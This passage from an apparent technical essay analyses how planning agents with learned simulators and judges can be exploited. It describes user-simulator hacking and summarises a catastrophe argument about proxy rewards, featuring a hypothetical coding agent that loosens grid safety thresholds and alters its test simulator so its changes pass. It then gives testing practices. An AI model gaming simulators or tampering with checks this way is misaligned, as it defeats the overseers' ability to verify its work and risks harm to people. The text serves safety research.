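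The simulated customer is still a learned model that the agent can exploit. It bases its replies on a written description of the customer's goal. An agent might learn that a certain question makes the simulator recite this description, or that a certain phrase makes it accept any offer. The database could then reach the target state and earn the agent the full reward, although a real customer would not have responded that way. This would be *user-simulator hacking*, a form of model exploitation in which the faulty dynamics are the simulated customer's replies. A check on the final database cannot detect it, because the final database is correct.

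Testing the agent with a different simulated customer can expose tricks that work only on the one used in training. The Simia-RL results are a partial test, since o4-mini supplied the environment in training and GPT-4.1 played the customer in the τ²-Bench evaluation. The small gains persisted, but language models can share weaknesses, and this test would miss a trick that works on both models. Varying the simulated customer during training, by sampling at a higher temperature or switching between models, would be similar to Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy in *Doom*. As in the game, too much randomness could make learning harder.

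### The catastrophe argument

Correcting the simulator doesn't fix the judge's errors and may make them more dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the best possible policy for a proxy reward. They argue that such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractical amount of information about what people want.

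Their argument concerns consequentialist objectives, such as a planning cost on the final state, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

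Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first acts without any information about its environment or its designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over. Let V₀ be the best average true reward such an agent can earn. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function, rearranging the world to suit that function with terrible results for people. Let V̄ be the best average true reward from optimizing an uninformed reward function, and let σ̄ be its standard deviation. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

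Their main theorem bounds the information that the proxy r̂ must carry about the true reward r* to keep average performance at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I is measured in bits. The KL term compares two weighted coins that land heads with probability V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, respectively. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

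Suppose that V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million. The KL term is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on 90,000. Making V̄ + σ̄/2 a million times smaller raises the KL term only to about 14 bits, so the requirement is large mainly because p is small.

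The designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which environment the agent will face. The simplest version of the proof has a million possible environments, each with its own set of attainable outcomes. A proxy that identifies a good outcome in one environment may be useless in the others, so the proxy needs about 4 bits for each environment.

The size of the real burden is much less certain. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the KL term counts only the bits needed to narrow the possibilities down to a safe outcome, so it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

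### Testing the conditions on a replanning agent

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which fit an agent that replans in a real environment to different degrees.

- **The agent optimizes perfectly in the true environment.** A planner with a learned model falls short of this, but observing real states and retraining on them bring it closer. Better dynamics therefore make the argument more relevant to a planner with a flawed judge. Bakshi and Bose's planner failed on the drawer with perfect dynamics for the same reason, though on a harmless scale.
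- **The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.** Replanning does not change this, because it leaves the judge alone. The condition fails if people correct the judge as they see what the agent does.
- **The objective scores only outcomes.** A planner that scores the predicted final state satisfies this. MONA does not, because an overseer also scores each action before its consequences are known.
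- **What people want is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.** This may be roughly true of an agent that can do almost anything. It is doubtful for a warehouse robot, because people designed the warehouse so that most of what a robot can do there is tolerable.
- **Ignorant behaviour is fairly safe.** This suits a coding agent whose random edits nobody would accept. It doesn't suit an agent that takes over a car at motorway speed, where ignorance itself could be fatal.

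*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different upper reference point, the value of what would happen if no agent were deployed. Its lower reference point is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase scores slightly below the upper point, while one that undoes most of the benefits of past human activity scores near the lower one. This definition does not treat random actions as a safe starting point.

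The least plausible condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. In practice, a single wish, such as "no blackouts", rules out an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes in the same group share the same reward and the bound depends on how easily an agent can reach a group. They argue that groups are about as hard to reach as single outcomes, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments.

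That assumption seems wrong for the grid. The agent cannot choose the weather or the demand for power, so it can almost never bring about one exact course of events, but it can usually prevent blackouts in one way or another. If it can nearly always reach some outcome in a good group, p is close to 1 and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 4. A defender of the argument can answer that "no blackouts" is too broad to be a group with a single reward, because the agent might prevent blackouts by harmful means. The group would have to be "no blackouts and nothing else went wrong", and conveying the second half may take a great deal of information. The paper contains no experiments, and it remains an open question whether a language model has already learned most of that information from human text.

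The strongest reply, which Marklund and colleagues raise themselves, is that the agent can keep learning what people want. The designer can comment on what it does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In the simple version of the proof, once everyone knows which of the million environments is the real one, the designer needs to supply information only about that one, which takes roughly 4 bits instead of 4 million. An agent that replans in small steps gives people time to provide this feedback. The reply fails if one of those steps does irreversible harm, or if people can't see that something has gone wrong, as when the coding agent alters the simulator they rely on.

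### The right amount of optimization

Marklund and colleagues also show that a modest amount of optimization can help even with a very crude proxy. They start from P₀, a uniform choice among the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. The constrained agent then optimizes the KL-penalized objective used for chatbots, with P₀ as the reference and λ = 1/β, so a larger λ means more optimization pressure. Their theorem, Goldilocks' Law, applies if some policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others. In that case, for any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within the budget and a λ that together give a higher average true reward than V₀.

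Suppose that two policies look equally good in advance but have true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. A proxy that scores the worse policy 0 and the better one 1 needs only one bit. At λ = 1, the agent chooses the better policy 73% of the time and earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.50 without the proxy.

More generally, for a small λ the true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and true rewards over P₀. A little optimization therefore helps whenever the two are positively correlated among the policies the agent starts with. Gao and colleagues' curves show the same pattern in trained models. The theorem does not give a way to find the right λ, and the gain it guarantees can be tiny.

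### Design choices

Using separate models to simulate and to judge is a reasonable precaution, but no experiment described here tests it directly. It would keep a model's own quirks from leading it to approve a refund it invented while simulating. It does not help when a sound judge is given a false report, and different models can make the same mistake. In one EnvSimBench case, four models from four companies predicted the same plausible but wrong status for a returned piece of equipment. Yue and Vance's vote of five judges failed for a similar reason.

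The evidence is better for running real tools where this is safe. LOGIGEN shows that the approach works at scale, and EnvSimBench shows how many errors it avoids. It is still an inference that real execution reduces exploitation, because neither study trained the same agent with real and simulated tools and compared the results. In EnvSimBench, simulators almost always recognize when an action changes nothing, but many such actions, like looking up a record, are usually safe to run for real. Simulators do worst on actions that change several things at once, which are often the ones a developer would most like to simulate. A sandbox, a separate copy of the software that cannot affect real customers, can solve this problem for actions on a database, but not for actions that affect pedestrians.

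Developers can also tie the amount of search to the measured accuracy of the models. Tian and colleagues tested part of this by stopping the search on Wall at its best iteration, but they chose that iteration using the true outcomes. No experiment here shows how to choose it from accuracy alone. The safe horizon gives a formula, but it requires the model's worst error, which is rarely known. For language-model simulators, a sensible extrapolation is to allow long simulated plans where each action changes little, and to require a real step before any plan that depends on a complicated change. Average accuracy would not distinguish these two cases.

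The best-tested practice is to increase search effort in stages and measure the true outcome at each stage. Tian and colleagues did this for world models, Gao and colleagues for reward models, and Bakshi and Bose for a learned scorer with both real and learned dynamics. An agent in which everything is learned needs the same test with one component replaced at a time:

1. Run the agent at several levels of search with its learned simulator and learned judge, and execute the chosen plans in a sandbox or under supervision.
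2. Repeat the runs with real execution in place of the simulator. If the true outcome no longer falls as search increases, the simulator was the main problem.
3. Repeat them with the learned simulator and a trusted check, such as an answer key or careful human review, in place of the judge. If the true outcome still falls, the simulator's errors are enough to cause harm by themselves.
4. If the agent has a learned safety check, compare its verdicts on the predicted states with its verdicts on the real ones. Harm that it detects only in the real states comes from the simulator.
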